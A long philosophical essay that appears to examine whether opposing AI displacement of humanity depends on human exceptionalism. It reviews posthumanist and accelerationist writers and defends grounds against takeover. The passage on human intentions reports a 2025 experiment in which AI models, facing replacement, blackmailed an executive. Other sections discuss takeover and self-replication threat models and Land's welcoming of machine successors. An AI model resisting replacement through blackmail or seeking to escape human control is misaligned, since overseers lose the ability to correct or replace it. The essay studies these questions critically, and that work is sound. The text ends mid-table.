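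Her account of what makes humans distinctive is less helpful here. She says that no other species can write a symphony, prove a theorem or build a telescope, but AI systems now compose music and prove theorems too. If these abilities were the reason for protecting humans, that reason would weaken as AI improved. The striving to go on living is a better starting point, because people want to keep living however capable machines become.

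Hayles's advice about AI is also in tension with her fear of self-directed machines. Catherine Bowden reports in *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, that Hayles wants people to let AI systems investigate the areas they find interesting and reject the rest. Hayles is thinking of creative work, and an AI that chooses its own art projects has not really escaped human control. But a developer who took the advice would be training systems to follow their own interests, and would need to know how far to let them.

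Mark C. Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia University, also starts from symbiosis. In *After The Human*, he describes people and technology as parasite and host, neither of which can exist without the other. He has type 1 diabetes and himself depends on a device on his belt that uses AI. Hayles fears machines that humans no longer control, but Taylor regards human control as an illusion. He argues that AI must become smarter than its makers if humanity is to live on, and asks why anyone should worry about aligning superintelligence with human values when those values are destroying the Earth.

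Taylor has a point if "human values" means the greed and carelessness that people often act on. But wanting humans and other forms of life to survive is a human value too, and it motivates his own argument. A superintelligence that didn't share it might wreck the biosphere faster than we are. Taylor seems to want an AI that acts on our better values instead of our worse ones, which is still a form of alignment. The device on his belt, for example, may well manage his blood sugar better than he could, but he can rely on it only because it is designed to keep him alive.

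### Herbrechter on letting AI replace us

Herbrechter rejects both of the views of AI that he thinks the public holds. One is that AI is the solution to every problem, so humans should hand over power for their own good. The other is that AI is the Terminator. He thinks AI is "still pretty 'stupid' in many respects" and is unlikely ever to be able to replace humans, unless we allow it by becoming more like artificial intelligences ourselves.

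This description of AI was already out of date when Herbrechter wrote it in May 2026. Ten months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that a version of its Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have improved enormously since then. They still make some foolish mistakes, so the qualifier "in many respects" makes Herbrechter's claim a little easier to defend. But a system that is foolish in some respects can still take people's jobs or do great damage if it is clever in others.

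Hayles has had the same difficulty. In June 2025 she said on The Good Robot that working out the height of a small stack of coins was an "inexplicable puzzle" for AI. She recognises the problem, and had admitted to Damiani two months earlier that parts of her book were already obsolete. Bowden also found some of the book's discussion of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, slightly dated. Anyone who cites AI's limitations as a reason not to worry about a takeover will have to keep finding new examples.

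Herbrechter puts "replace" in quotation marks, so he may mean that a machine could never be what a human being is. No benchmark could refute that, and it may be true. But a machine doesn't have to be human to run a ministry, and the people the ministry governs could lose their say over it without being "replaced" in that sense.

He also argues that whenever people accept that AI is at least as good as they are at something, they give up a piece of themselves and become more dependent. He compares this to what Kant called self-inflicted immaturity, the habit of letting others think for us when we could think for ourselves. He concludes that people should work toward AI that assists them, rather than AI that can replace them. His argument is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

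Herbrechter's warning needs some qualification as advice to an individual. If a program finds tumours more accurately than a radiologist, her patients are better off if she admits it. She becomes dependent in the way Herbrechter fears when she can no longer check the program's work or can no longer refuse to use it. He is right that people who admit a machine is better can easily lose the ability to do without it, but that loss is not inevitable.

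The phrase "unless we let it" also leaves unclear who "we" are. A translator who refuses to use AI may lose her clients to one who does, and she can't refuse on behalf of the whole profession. Ferrando's question about who wears the crown therefore applies to Herbrechter too, because the people who decide whether AI replaces human work are mostly not the people who do that work. Herbrechter partly acknowledges this when he complains that the leaders of a few giant technology companies seem to believe that taking humans out of "driving the planet" would be safer for everyone, as with driverless cars.

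He isn't the only posthumanist to have become more wary. *Humanism strikes back?*, a recent academic article on self-development and generative AI, says scholars in the field seem to have welcomed AI because it could unsettle humanist ideas, and questions that early enthusiasm.

### Does the danger lie in human intentions?

Ferrando and Herbrechter both attribute the danger mainly to people. In the original essay, Ferrando writes that the enemy "may not be AI, but the human intentions" behind it. A Russian journal published a translation three years later, *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?* (Ferrando, 2025). Its abstract calls human intentions "the real source of danger" without qualification, though the translated text keeps the "may". Herbrechter grants that AI could develop a "life" of its own and says that this danger "certainly exists". But he thinks it exists because certain people,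 corporations and institutions want AI to come alive, and push it in directions that seem to them profitable or just "cool".

AI could do terrible harm without anyone intending it. In an UnHerd article on Lovelock's book, the science writer Tom Chivers describes how a machine could cause disaster by doing exactly what it was told, but in a very literal and unpredictable way. Suppose a well-meaning health minister asks an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists, and it follows the instruction by making it harder for sick people to join them.

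Hayles partly shares the takeover argument's point about training. She told The Good Robot that software is overwhelmingly predictable, with neural networks as the one exception. A programmer's intentions therefore determine much less about a neural network than about a payroll program.

In an experiment Anthropic reported in June 2025, its researchers gave AI models from several companies harmless business goals and access to the email of fictional businesses. In some runs, a model found emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. No one was really harmed, and because the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But no one had instructed the models to blackmail anybody, and it is very unlikely that any of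 the companies had wanted to build a model that would.

Ferrando and Herbrechter could reply that they never said the intentions had to be malicious. People decide to build a system that nobody fully understands and to sell it before the tests are finished, perhaps for money, for prestige, or because they fear a competitor. If these people wanted different things, the dangerous system wouldn't exist. This is a fair point about responsibility, and it gives lawmakers a reason to focus on the companies.

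Scrutinizing the owners of AI is still only part of an answer. If a mining company builds a dam cheaply and it bursts, the company is to blame, but kinder people in charge would have made the dam stronger only if they had also known what was wrong with it. Similarly, a well-meaning charity that trained a powerful AI system with today's methods would still have to find out what goals the system had learned. Herbrechter gives better advice elsewhere in the same text, where he tells readers not to trust anyone, "be they humans, machines or cyborgs", because following it would mean inspecting the machine as well as its owners.

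## Theorists who accept or welcome the end of humanity

Unlike Ferrando and Herbrechter, some theorists who share much of their vocabulary do not take it for granted that humanity is worth saving. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about two camps that agree on little except that humanity should be on its way to extinction. Broadly, one camp wants this to spare the rest of nature, and the other to make room for something more advanced.

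Patricia MacCormack wants *extinction without successors*, in which humans die out and nobody takes over their position. Nick Land expects *extinction with successors*, in which another kind of being, probably an artificial one, inherits the planet and whatever power humans had over it. Claire Colebrook and David Roden don't fit neatly into either camp, but neither takes for granted that human survival must come first.

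### MacCormack on ending human reproduction

MacCormack is a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge. The introduction to her 2020 book, *The Ahuman Manifesto*, reduces the book's practical advice to "go vegan, don't breed".

The argument starts with animals. In an entry for *The Posthuman Glossary*, later reposted online, MacCormack (2020) objects that animal rights campaigners defend animals by showing how much they resemble humans. Wolfe makes the same complaint, but MacCormack goes further. She argues that whatever people say about animals is human knowledge, which animals can neither agree to nor answer. She borrows the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea of a victim who can't be a plaintiff because the court hears only its own language. She concludes that people should stop using animals for any purpose, stop claiming to speak for them, and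 leave them alone.

Someone could accept all of this and still have children, raising them as vegans. MacCormack's case for extinction also depends on the claim that humans are a "parasitic detrimental species" whose continued presence harms the rest of life.

MacCormack wants people to choose extinction. In Anglia Ruskin University's *Book advocates embracing human extinction*, she denies advocating "mass death, genocide or eugenics" and says that if people stop reproducing, "no life is lost, no being is mourned". The last generations would care for one another, for animals and for the Earth. In *If the world is dystopic, why fear an apocalypse?*, a review of her book, Novák (2021) also reads her as wanting a slow, voluntary end. But he quotes a passage in which she writes that "all humans should be neutered" and calls this the opposite of eugenics because it makes no exceptions.

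A proposal can treat everyone alike without having their consent. Suppose 99% of people accepted the manifesto and had no children. If the remaining 80 million or so doubled in number every fifty years, the population would return to eight billion in about 330 years, all descended from people MacCormack had failed to convince. Voluntary extinction therefore requires everyone to agree, including the children of anyone who holds out. The only alternative is force, which she rejects.

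Novák mainly worries about *ecofascism*, which blames environmental damage on there being too many people, usually in Asia and Africa. MacCormack doesn't single out any group, but she describes her philosophy as an inoculation against "the virus of humans", and Novák objects that she ignores how much people differ in their contributions to the damage. These differences are also a problem for her argument. A herder in Chad does far less harm than an oil executive in Houston, so if harm is the reason to stop having children, the herder has much less reason to stop than the executive.

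### Why she has no use for AI heirs

MacCormack doesn't want anything to replace humanity. She defines the "ahuman" as something that gives up human privilege without starting a new version of posthumanism that would continue human habits "albeit in a mutated form". An AI system that learned to think from human writing sounds very much like a continuation of this kind.

MacCormack's concern is also for living things. Alexander's hostile review in Philosophy Now, *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, quotes her mocking a kind of posthuman philosophy "where a chair is no different to a cow or a human". Alexander thinks this is unfair to those philosophers, who hold that all things are equally objects but don't claim that all objects are equal. The remark may well be unfair, but it suggests that she wouldn't want people removed to make room for servers.

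Even if AI systems had rich inner lives, her reasons for wanting humans gone would count against many possible successors. A machine civilisation would need mines, factories and power stations, as ours does. Humans at least have a selfish reason to keep the air breathable and the rivers clean, which machines might lack. Human civilisation currently uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If our successors' energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would increase tenfold each century and match the absorbed sunlight in less than 400 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would kill most animals long before then.

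If the successors stopped growing, or moved into outer space as Moravec hoped, MacCormack would have no complaint on the animals' behalf, but she would still have no reason to want the successors. She wants humans to leave their space to the animals, whereas Shiller would consider displacing animals to make room for artificial beings.

She would probably distrust even a kindly AI that restored the forests after humans were gone. It would be one more manager deciding what is good for creatures that can't answer, and she thinks we should leave them alone.

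### Colebrook on what people want to save

The cultural theorist Claire Colebrook asks what people mean when they say that humanity must survive. The introduction to her *Death of the PostHuman* (2014), quoted on the blog synthetic zerØ, begins by distinguishing three senses of extinction. The first is the sixth great extinction, the mass dying of species that scientists think may now be under way. The second is the extinction of other species by humans. The third is the power of humans to destroy what makes them human, which they could do while everyone was still alive.

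Colebrook criticizes posthumanists as strongly as humanists. Many posthumanists respond to human arrogance by saying that humans were always part of a creative, interconnected web of life. She calls this "ultrahumanism" because it credits life in general with the qualities that people used to admire in themselves. It also understates human responsibility, since humans did set themselves apart from the rest of life enough to damage the climate.

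In *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023) she argues that the "world" heroes save in disaster films is usually the affluent modern way of life, and that the horror of losing it is largely the horror of having to live as many poor people already do. In the 2009 film *2012*, for example, governments secretly build huge arks and sell places on them for a billion euros each, and humanity survives a flood that drowns nearly everyone.

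This is a useful warning about plans to save humanity from AI. If the survival of the species outweighs everything else, it could justify doing terrible things to people alive now. Rich people often say "humanity" when they mean themselves, but that doesn't show there is nothing else to save, since the people left outside the arks also wanted to live. *Calamity Theory*, a book by humanities scholars who share some of Colebrook's suspicions, criticises philosophers of existential risk for ignoring whose bodies societies treat as expendable. It still concludes that we can improve our ways of "living and dying together without veering toward either salvation or apocalypse".

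Colebrook belongs in this section because she won't assume that human survival is good. A critic can fairly say that this leaves her without a ready objection to displacement, but she is far from endorsing it. She proposes no successor and no way of ending humanity, so she has nothing for people to consent to, and she doesn't welcome AI as an heir.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden's *Posthuman Life* (2015) gives the most exact account of what a posthuman would be. The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?* explains that Roden distinguishes his "speculative posthumanism" from both transhumanism and critical posthumanism. He claims only that our technology could give rise to beings that aren't human, not that they would be better than us.

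Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, builds the definition in four steps:

1. Humans live in a network that includes their languages, cities, laws, machines and domestic animals. Roden calls the whole network the "Wide Human".
2. A thing is widely human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it. A toothbrush therefore counts, and so does a pet pig.
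3. A "wide descendant" is anything that a technical process produces from some part of the network, or from an earlier wide descendant. It may be biological, mechanical or a mixture.
4. A posthuman is a wide descendant that has left the network because of some technical change, or the descendant of one that has.

Roden (2018) adds in *Disconnection at the Limit* that a posthuman must be an agent, since otherwise a discarded mobile phone would be posthuman. He describes posthumans as "feral technological entities".

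Roden defines posthumans by their independence from people, not by their intelligence. A chatbot cleverer than any human is not posthuman while people still have to make its chips and run its power stations, but a colony of rather stupid robots on the Moon might be if they could repair themselves and build more of their kind. Disconnection is therefore different from disempowerment. An AI dictator that kept people alive to maintain its hardware would have disempowered them without disconnecting, whereas the robots on the Moon might disconnect without taking anything from anyone. In Roden's account, posthumans could exist alongside us without replacing us, but people would lose the influence they have when machines need them.

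Roden argues that we can't judge posthumans in advance. If humans had an *essence*, a property that nothing human could lack, we could evaluate a posthuman by what it had lost. For example, if the essence were the capacity to choose one's own way of life, a being without that capacity would have suffered a clear loss. Roden rejects essences in favour of a flat ontology, in which a species or a society is a very large individual instead of an example of a type. On this view, becoming posthuman resembles a branch splitting from a tree, and we can't infer from the split what the branch will be like.

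He also expects the important features of posthumans to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody can work them out from the starting conditions without letting the process run. He gives the example of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, nineteenth-century logicians whose work later helped make programming languages possible, though nobody at the time could have predicted how computers would affect the world.

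In 2013 Roden thought that people might still come to understand posthumans by studying them once they existed. In 2018 he considered an extreme case, the "hyperplastic" agent, which can rewrite any part of itself. If mental states depend on physical ones but cannot be inferred from them, this agent could never tell what a change to its body would make it believe or want. It would therefore have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and we could not understand it, because we rely on those ideas to understand one another. Roden admits that such an agent, or anything close to it, may be impossible.

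Roden concludes that "we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans", because we ought to evaluate the results of our technology and can evaluate posthumans only once they exist. He considers the objection that we should be cautious because some disconnections could kill everybody. He replies that a rule against anything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A milder rule would require evidence of danger before forbidding a technology, but he argues that such evidence would appear only when the technology was nearly ready.

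Information is valuable only if people can still act on it. Suppose posthumans are equally likely to be good for everyone (valued at 10) or disastrous (−100). If we could see the result and undo a disaster, with a total loss of 1, the experiment's expected value would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If we couldn't undo it, the expected value would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Roden's own definition makes it more likely that we couldn't, because a disconnected being no longer depends on anything we could take away from it. He allows that disconnection may happen by degrees, however, and a slow, partial disconnection might leave time to turn back.

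The definition also makes warning signs easier to find than he suggests. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, obtain computing power and keep running. Such tests can show that machines are getting closer to going feral, though not whether feral machines would live well.

Roden is no more helpful to people who want a say in the matter. He argues that no state could properly decide whether to allow disconnection, because the decision might change who has a right to take part in it. But parliaments routinely pass laws that affect future voters without cancelling the votes of people alive now. He treats AI as one of several possible routes to disconnection and doesn't campaign for it. The review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the book's ending surprisingly optimistic, and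 quotes his suggestion that what looks to us like a moral danger could be an opportunity to explore valuable "states of being" that we don't yet know about.

### Land on capitalism and machine intelligence

The English philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick until 1998. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes Land's best-known sentence, from 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings, describes a wish to "accelerate the obsolescence of humankind". His work is the main source of *accelerationism*, which originally meant the idea that capitalism's disruptive tendencies should go further and faster. Factions on both the left and right have since used the word for their own programmes.

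Land sees capitalism and artificial intelligence as the same process at different stages. A factory owner who spends profits on better machines can undersell a rival who spends them on luxuries, and then has even more to spend on machines. Without anyone having to plan it, the market rewards whatever keeps this loop going, eventually including machines that design better machines. People take part as workers, inventors and customers, but only as long as the loop depends on them.

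In "Machinic Desire", Land presents this as science fiction. He writes that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* dates the claim to 1993 and identifies the enemy's resources as mankind. Apart from the time travel, this is close to the forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which competition removes people from one institution after another. Kulveit and colleagues want to stop the process, whereas Land sides with the machines.

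Human consent plays no part in Land's account. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes an "implosion of social decision-making capability". Doing anything would now take too long, he writes, so "events increasingly just happen". *The no-human future* (2026) contrasts him with the terrorists and "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a weapon for making a revolution, and describes his vision as much darker. Kritik Bakış describes a more cheerful response in Silicon Valley, where some people reason that if an AI takeover is inevitable, they may as well join it. If Land is right, however, joining would not put them on a winning side, because there is none for humans.

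Critics have attacked the premise that capitalism produces anything so radical. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* complained that capitalism no longer produced the innovation Land credited it with, and that people could hope for little more than slightly better consumer gadgets. Progress in AI has made that complaint look dated. The claim that nobody can slow the process is easier to dispute. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023, although they still worked and could earn money. Whether or not this was wise, a rich industrial country deliberately gave up a powerful technology. Stopping AI would be far harder because rival countries would have to stop together, but they might overcome that practical difficulty.

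Land also needs a reason to prefer the machines. In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", he attacked the common view among AI safety writers that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would outcompete one that served some other purpose. That might be true, but like the e/acc appeal to the "will of the universe", it gives nobody a reason to want the winner. (Land has little patience with morality and might not care. A reader who wants to know what we should do has to.)

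### What these writers add to decentering

Overy (2015) describes Nick Land's thought as anti-anthropocentric in a doctoral thesis, *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*. The description also fits MacCormack and Roden, and Colebrook at least refuses to judge what is good by whether humans survive. So the charge against posthumanism is true of some theorists. Once people stop treating human survival as an automatic priority, they have to give reasons for prioritizing it, and some theorists don't find those reasons convincing.

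But decentering humans doesn't by itself justify their extinction. If whales and people both count, the disappearance of people is still a loss, and anyone who recommends it has to explain what outweighs that loss.

MacCormack answers that humans do more harm than good and will continue to. The claim about harm is plausible for the present, given what people have done to forests, oceans and farm animals, but the claim that it will continue is a forecast about everything humans might ever do. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which no other species could have done, and a similar mission might one day save most of the species on Earth. The much smaller human population that Haraway imagines would also remove much of the harm without ending humanity. MacCormack could reply, with some justification, that people have promised to reform before.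 But that reply rests on pessimism about human behaviour, and people can give up anthropocentrism without accepting that pessimism.

Roden adds a willingness to run a very large risk to find out what posthumans are like. Land adds that whatever wins the competition deserves our allegiance, or at least that resisting it is pointless. His position is the furthest from critical posthumanism because he stops ranking humans above everything else only to give intelligence that rank.

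MacCormack could even oppose an AI takeover. Someone who accepts her manifesto could consistently campaign against a data centre that would drain a wetland, and against machines that would drain every wetland, without believing that humans are worth more than other animals. But the manifesto would give them much less reason to oppose machines that protected wetlands and let people die out peacefully.

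## Whether opposing displacement requires human exceptionalism

According to premise 1 of the charge, an objection to AI displacing humanity must rest on a worth or standing that only humans have. Someone who opposed wetland-draining machines for the animals' sake would be a counterexample. The more important question is whether people can also object to more attractive kinds of displacement without relying on human exceptionalism.

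People can assume human exceptionalism without noticing it. One test is to imagine intelligent octopuses who have lived on a distant planet for a million years, and human settlers who arrive planning to replace them. If an objection to AI displacing humans would work just as well for the octopuses against the settlers, it doesn't depend on humans being worth more than other beings.

### The interests of people now alive

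Most people who fear an AI takeover fear that it would kill or impoverish them and everyone they know. Death and poverty would be bad for the octopuses too, so this objection easily passes the test.

A successionist can agree that these harms count, but say that the welfare of countless happier successors outweighs them. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a long enough future can outweigh existing people's losses whatever fixed weight we give them, but a limit on what anyone may do to those people can hold however long the future is. The successionist may then say that this limit amounts to human exceptionalism, because we cull deer to protect a forest but nobody proposes killing people for that purpose.

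This is a fair complaint about how people treat deer, but the limit doesn't depend on ranking anyone's worth. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, but their reason isn't that she is worth more than the five. Someone who wants to be consistent can extend the same protection to octopuses, and perhaps deer, and still object to the takeover.

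The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior beings. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports that Savulescu would still let a human resist a superior being who wanted to kill him for the sake of a better world, but only out of self-interest, as a soldier might have good reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, and he is right, because a soldier's self-interest in deserting doesn't show that the war is wrong. But opponents of AI takeover don't have to appeal to self-interest. A nurse who tries to stop machines from killing her patients is acting for their sake, and she can explain why without mentioning their species.

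### Freedom from unchecked power

These interests don't explain what would be wrong with AI rulers who kept everyone healthy and comfortable. Krook's answer was that a free person isn't subject to anyone's arbitrary power, even a kind master's. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of this idea in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, you are unfree if someone else can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. A slave whose owner lets her do what she likes is still unfree, because the owner could stop her at any time.

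Pettit thinks the power to interfere with people is compatible with their freedom when they can control it. A tax office takes people's money, for example, but in a decent state taxpayers can challenge the bill in court and vote out the government that set the rate.

Even if AI systems ran the hospitals, courts and farms so well that nobody had a serious complaint, people who couldn't correct or replace these systems would depend on them continuing to treat people well. In *The Human Prejudice*, the moral philosopher Bernard Williams held that the only moral question about our relations with other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't answer back, but that a man who thinks this about women is already prejudiced. Permanent disempowerment would put humans in the animals' position, because nobody would have to listen to the arguments they could still make.

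A successionist might object that a master can always turn cruel, whereas developers might train an AI so thoroughly to serve people's interests that it could never turn on them, and power that nobody can abuse hardly seems arbitrary. But on Pettit's account, it also matters who controls the AI. If a company fixed its character years ago and nobody can revise it now, the people living under it have no control over it, and any mistake in its training is permanent. If they can revise it, it neither dominates them nor has displaced them.

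Consent is a related ground, and the octopuses could appeal to it too. But it is hard to tell when people have really given it. Teslo describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and that AI rule was much better than everyone dying. If people accept AI rule only because they expect to die otherwise, their acceptance doesn't count for much as consent, especially when the companies asking for it helped create the danger.

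There is also little sign that the public accepts it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 Americans, and Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. But this is only one country's opinion about futures that few people have considered for long.

### Bernard Williams on taking our own side

Many people care more about humans simply because they are human. Williams defends this attitude without claiming that humans are superior. He denies that there is any "cosmic point of view" from which things matter more or less, so he rejects both the humanist belief that the universe takes a special interest in us and the inference from its size that we are insignificant. If Williams is right, nobody can take the point of view of the universe, as Sutton asks us to. Human beings matter more *to us*,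 and he thinks that is reason enough to rescue them from a burning building.

Critics such as Peter Singer would replace "human" with properties like self-awareness and rationality, which some AI systems might have. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human doesn't. If the critics answer that we care about those properties, we care about humans too. If they answer that a world with more self-awareness is simply better, they are again relying on a cosmic scale of value. Savulescu objects that some things, such as pain, give us reasons regardless of what we care about. Grau replies that if such reasons exist, humans might have one to care about humanity.

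Williams is less convincing when he attacks impartiality itself. Some utilitarians ask what an ideal observer who took on everyone's suffering equally would want, and Williams thinks anyone guided by such an experience would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both point out that the observer could take on everyone's happiness as well. Grau doubts that happiness would console a sane person in that position, and compares such a person to Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who wouldn't build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau may be right about what a person could bear, but that doesn't show that impartial concern is a mistake, and partiality can be defended without this argument.

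Williams's essay ends with a thought experiment about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much more successful than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams then supposes that they might conclude that humans can't be reformed, and that things will never improve here until someone removes us. Some people would collaborate with the aliens on principle, while others would organise to defend humanity. Williams thinks the defenders would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we favour humans for being human. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

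Singer answered that he was on the side that does what is right. His reply has some force because white supremacists are also loyal to their own kind, and one of them could say that white people matter more "to us" without claiming any cosmic importance for them.

Williams replies that racists have usually felt they needed further reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, and that these reasons were false. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Savulescu objects that a racist could simply drop the excuses. Grau thinks this misses the point because Williams was describing how prejudices have actually worked. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also thinks readers have misunderstood the essay. But Williams grants that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent, and a racist who stopped making excuses would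 be no better for it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a firmer basis for partiality towards humans. They doubt that we would use every resource to save people from a burning building if we knew they were permanently unconscious, which suggests that we rescue people mostly because they are persons. But they find it plausible that you may save a trapped human instead of a trapped friendly alien when both are persons and you have time to save only one, just as you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers. They suggest that this is because humans developed their distinctive abilities together, over a long biological and cultural history. They consider this a weak reason, which applies only once we have met our duties to persons of every kind.

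A racist could also appeal to a shared history, so what people do with their partiality seems to matter more than its source. A father may read bedtime stories to his own children and not to the neighbours', but he may not steal the neighbours' food for them. White supremacists use loyalty to justify taking from other people or oppressing them, whereas people who resisted removal by AI would be using it to protect their own lives and institutions. Williams compares the resisters to a group defending its identity against another that wants to dominate or assimilate it, and mentions the Basques. A Basque doesn't have to rank Basques above other Spaniards to want the Basque language to survive. This argument justifies resistance only to a real threat, so it wouldn't excuse cruelty to harmless AI systems.

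Partiality also depends on who belongs to "us". Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still count them as human in the everyday sense, which doesn't depend on genetics. A successionist might welcome this reply, because AI systems could perhaps become part of "us" in the same way. But they would have to do so by living with people, which systems that replaced everyone could not do.

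### Cohen on keeping what already exists

Late in life, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and later realised that he could make an even more beautiful *Eve* if he destroyed *David* and reused the material. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to do it. Cohen thinks this treats *David* as a mere container for beauty, when we ought to value the statue itself.

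Cohen calls this *particular value*. He also recognises *personal value*, which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress may have for the woman who wore it. He thinks we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they are valuable creatures and because they are us. The octopuses could say the same about themselves, and we could value them as particular creatures too. Shiller's case for replacement is a clear example of the attitude Cohen opposes, since it treats people as places where welfare occurs, to be replaced by better ones.

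Cohen admits that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, though he thinks we should still mourn what we gave up. This helps successionists, who expect the gain to be enormous. Someone who wouldn't exchange *David* for one slightly better statue might exchange it for ten thousand of them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, defends a similar bias by arguing that we become attached to things in our lives and that breaking those attachments is painful. If that is the whole justification, it gives little protection to things people no longer care about.

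Successionists may also call this *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for whatever happens to exist. Under a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006, someone who thinks it would be bad for people to become more intelligent should say whether it would also be bad for them to become less intelligent and, if so, why the present level is best. But Cohen doesn't need to say that it is best, just as parents who refuse to exchange their daughter for a cleverer child don't have to believe that she is the best possible daughter.

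Another response is to include history in the calculation. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, a 2021 article, points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. Pugh and colleagues also think that history explains much of our attachment to *David*. If Michelangelo had just finished *Eve* when he thought of something better, we would mind much less if he started again. A successionist who accepts this has to count the loss of humanity's roughly 300,000 years of history, whereas a new machine civilisation would begin with almost none.

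Someone can want to preserve a forest although no tree in it lives for ever. In the same way, we can want to conserve humanity and the practices people hand down, although everyone now alive will die eventually whatever happens with AI. One of these practices is running our own affairs, so Cohen's argument can apply to disempowerment as well as extinction.

### Harm to other living beings

The wetland campaigner's objection applies to any AI systems that would destroy other creatures' habitats, for example by covering the land with solar panels and data centres.

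A successionist can use this objection to argue for displacement. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives on factory farms, and have driven many species to extinction. If animals could choose, they might well choose to have machines displace humans. This reply is unusually strong because it accepts the objection.

This argument depends on the machines being kinder than we are, and nobody knows whether they would be. People could also take the less drastic step of no longer keeping chickens in such conditions, while remaining in charge. Williams observes that other animals will never speak for themselves, so humans will always act as their trustees. We have often been bad trustees, but campaigners can change people's minds, and they might have no way to change the mind of an AI ruler that turned out to care even less. So harm to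 other beings is a good reason to oppose careless machines, but not ones that had shown they would treat animals better than we do.

### Samuel, Vallor and a new humanism

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article on successionists, wants a "new humanism" to oppose them. Samuel described what it might involve in "How to Fall in Love with Humanity Again", a May interview with the philosopher Shannon Vallor (University of Edinburgh, *Vox.com Interview*, 2026). Samuel finds it inadequate to look for fixed traits that make humans unique, or to value humans only as they are now, because people have always altered themselves, for example with fasting, eyeglasses and antidepressants. Samuel could be excited about a future shared by animals, conscious AIs and augmented humans.

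Vallor agrees that we need a new humanism and shares much of the posthumanists' criticism of the old one, but denies that this criticism makes humans dispensable. In Vallor's view, we depend on a much larger living system, and our value is bound up with that of the other beings in it. This humanism allows for machine minds, though Vallor doesn't think today's chatbots have them.

Vallor also holds that morality belongs to a form of life. One way to understand this is that creatures like us have moral rules because we are vulnerable, depend on one another and have to live together. The rules make sense within that kind of life, and the universe has no separate moral point of view. So a successionist who says that the universe would be better off without us is using moral language where it no longer has a clear meaning. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) makes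 the related complaint that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human.

A successionist might answer that AI systems could have a form of life of their own, with a morality that lets them replace us. On Vallor's view, neither side could then appeal to a neutral judge, but we wouldn't be obliged to give in. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who thought that an attacking tiger is in the right and so is the man who kills it. That would be a grim way to live with another intelligent species. Vallor's view should therefore be combined with principles that both sides could recognise, such as the objection to unchecked power.

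Vallor comes closest to exceptionalism in suggesting that, as far as we know, only humans have to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently from the day before. But Vallor doesn't claim that this difference makes humans worth more.

### From takeover to willing handover

None of the five grounds depends on humans being worth more than other beings, so premise 1 is false. A reader who still distrusts partiality needs only one of the other grounds. However, the grounds don't work equally well against every kind of displacement.

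| Ground | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Handover everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Strong | Depends on speed and living standards | Weak, unless they are mistaken about the results |
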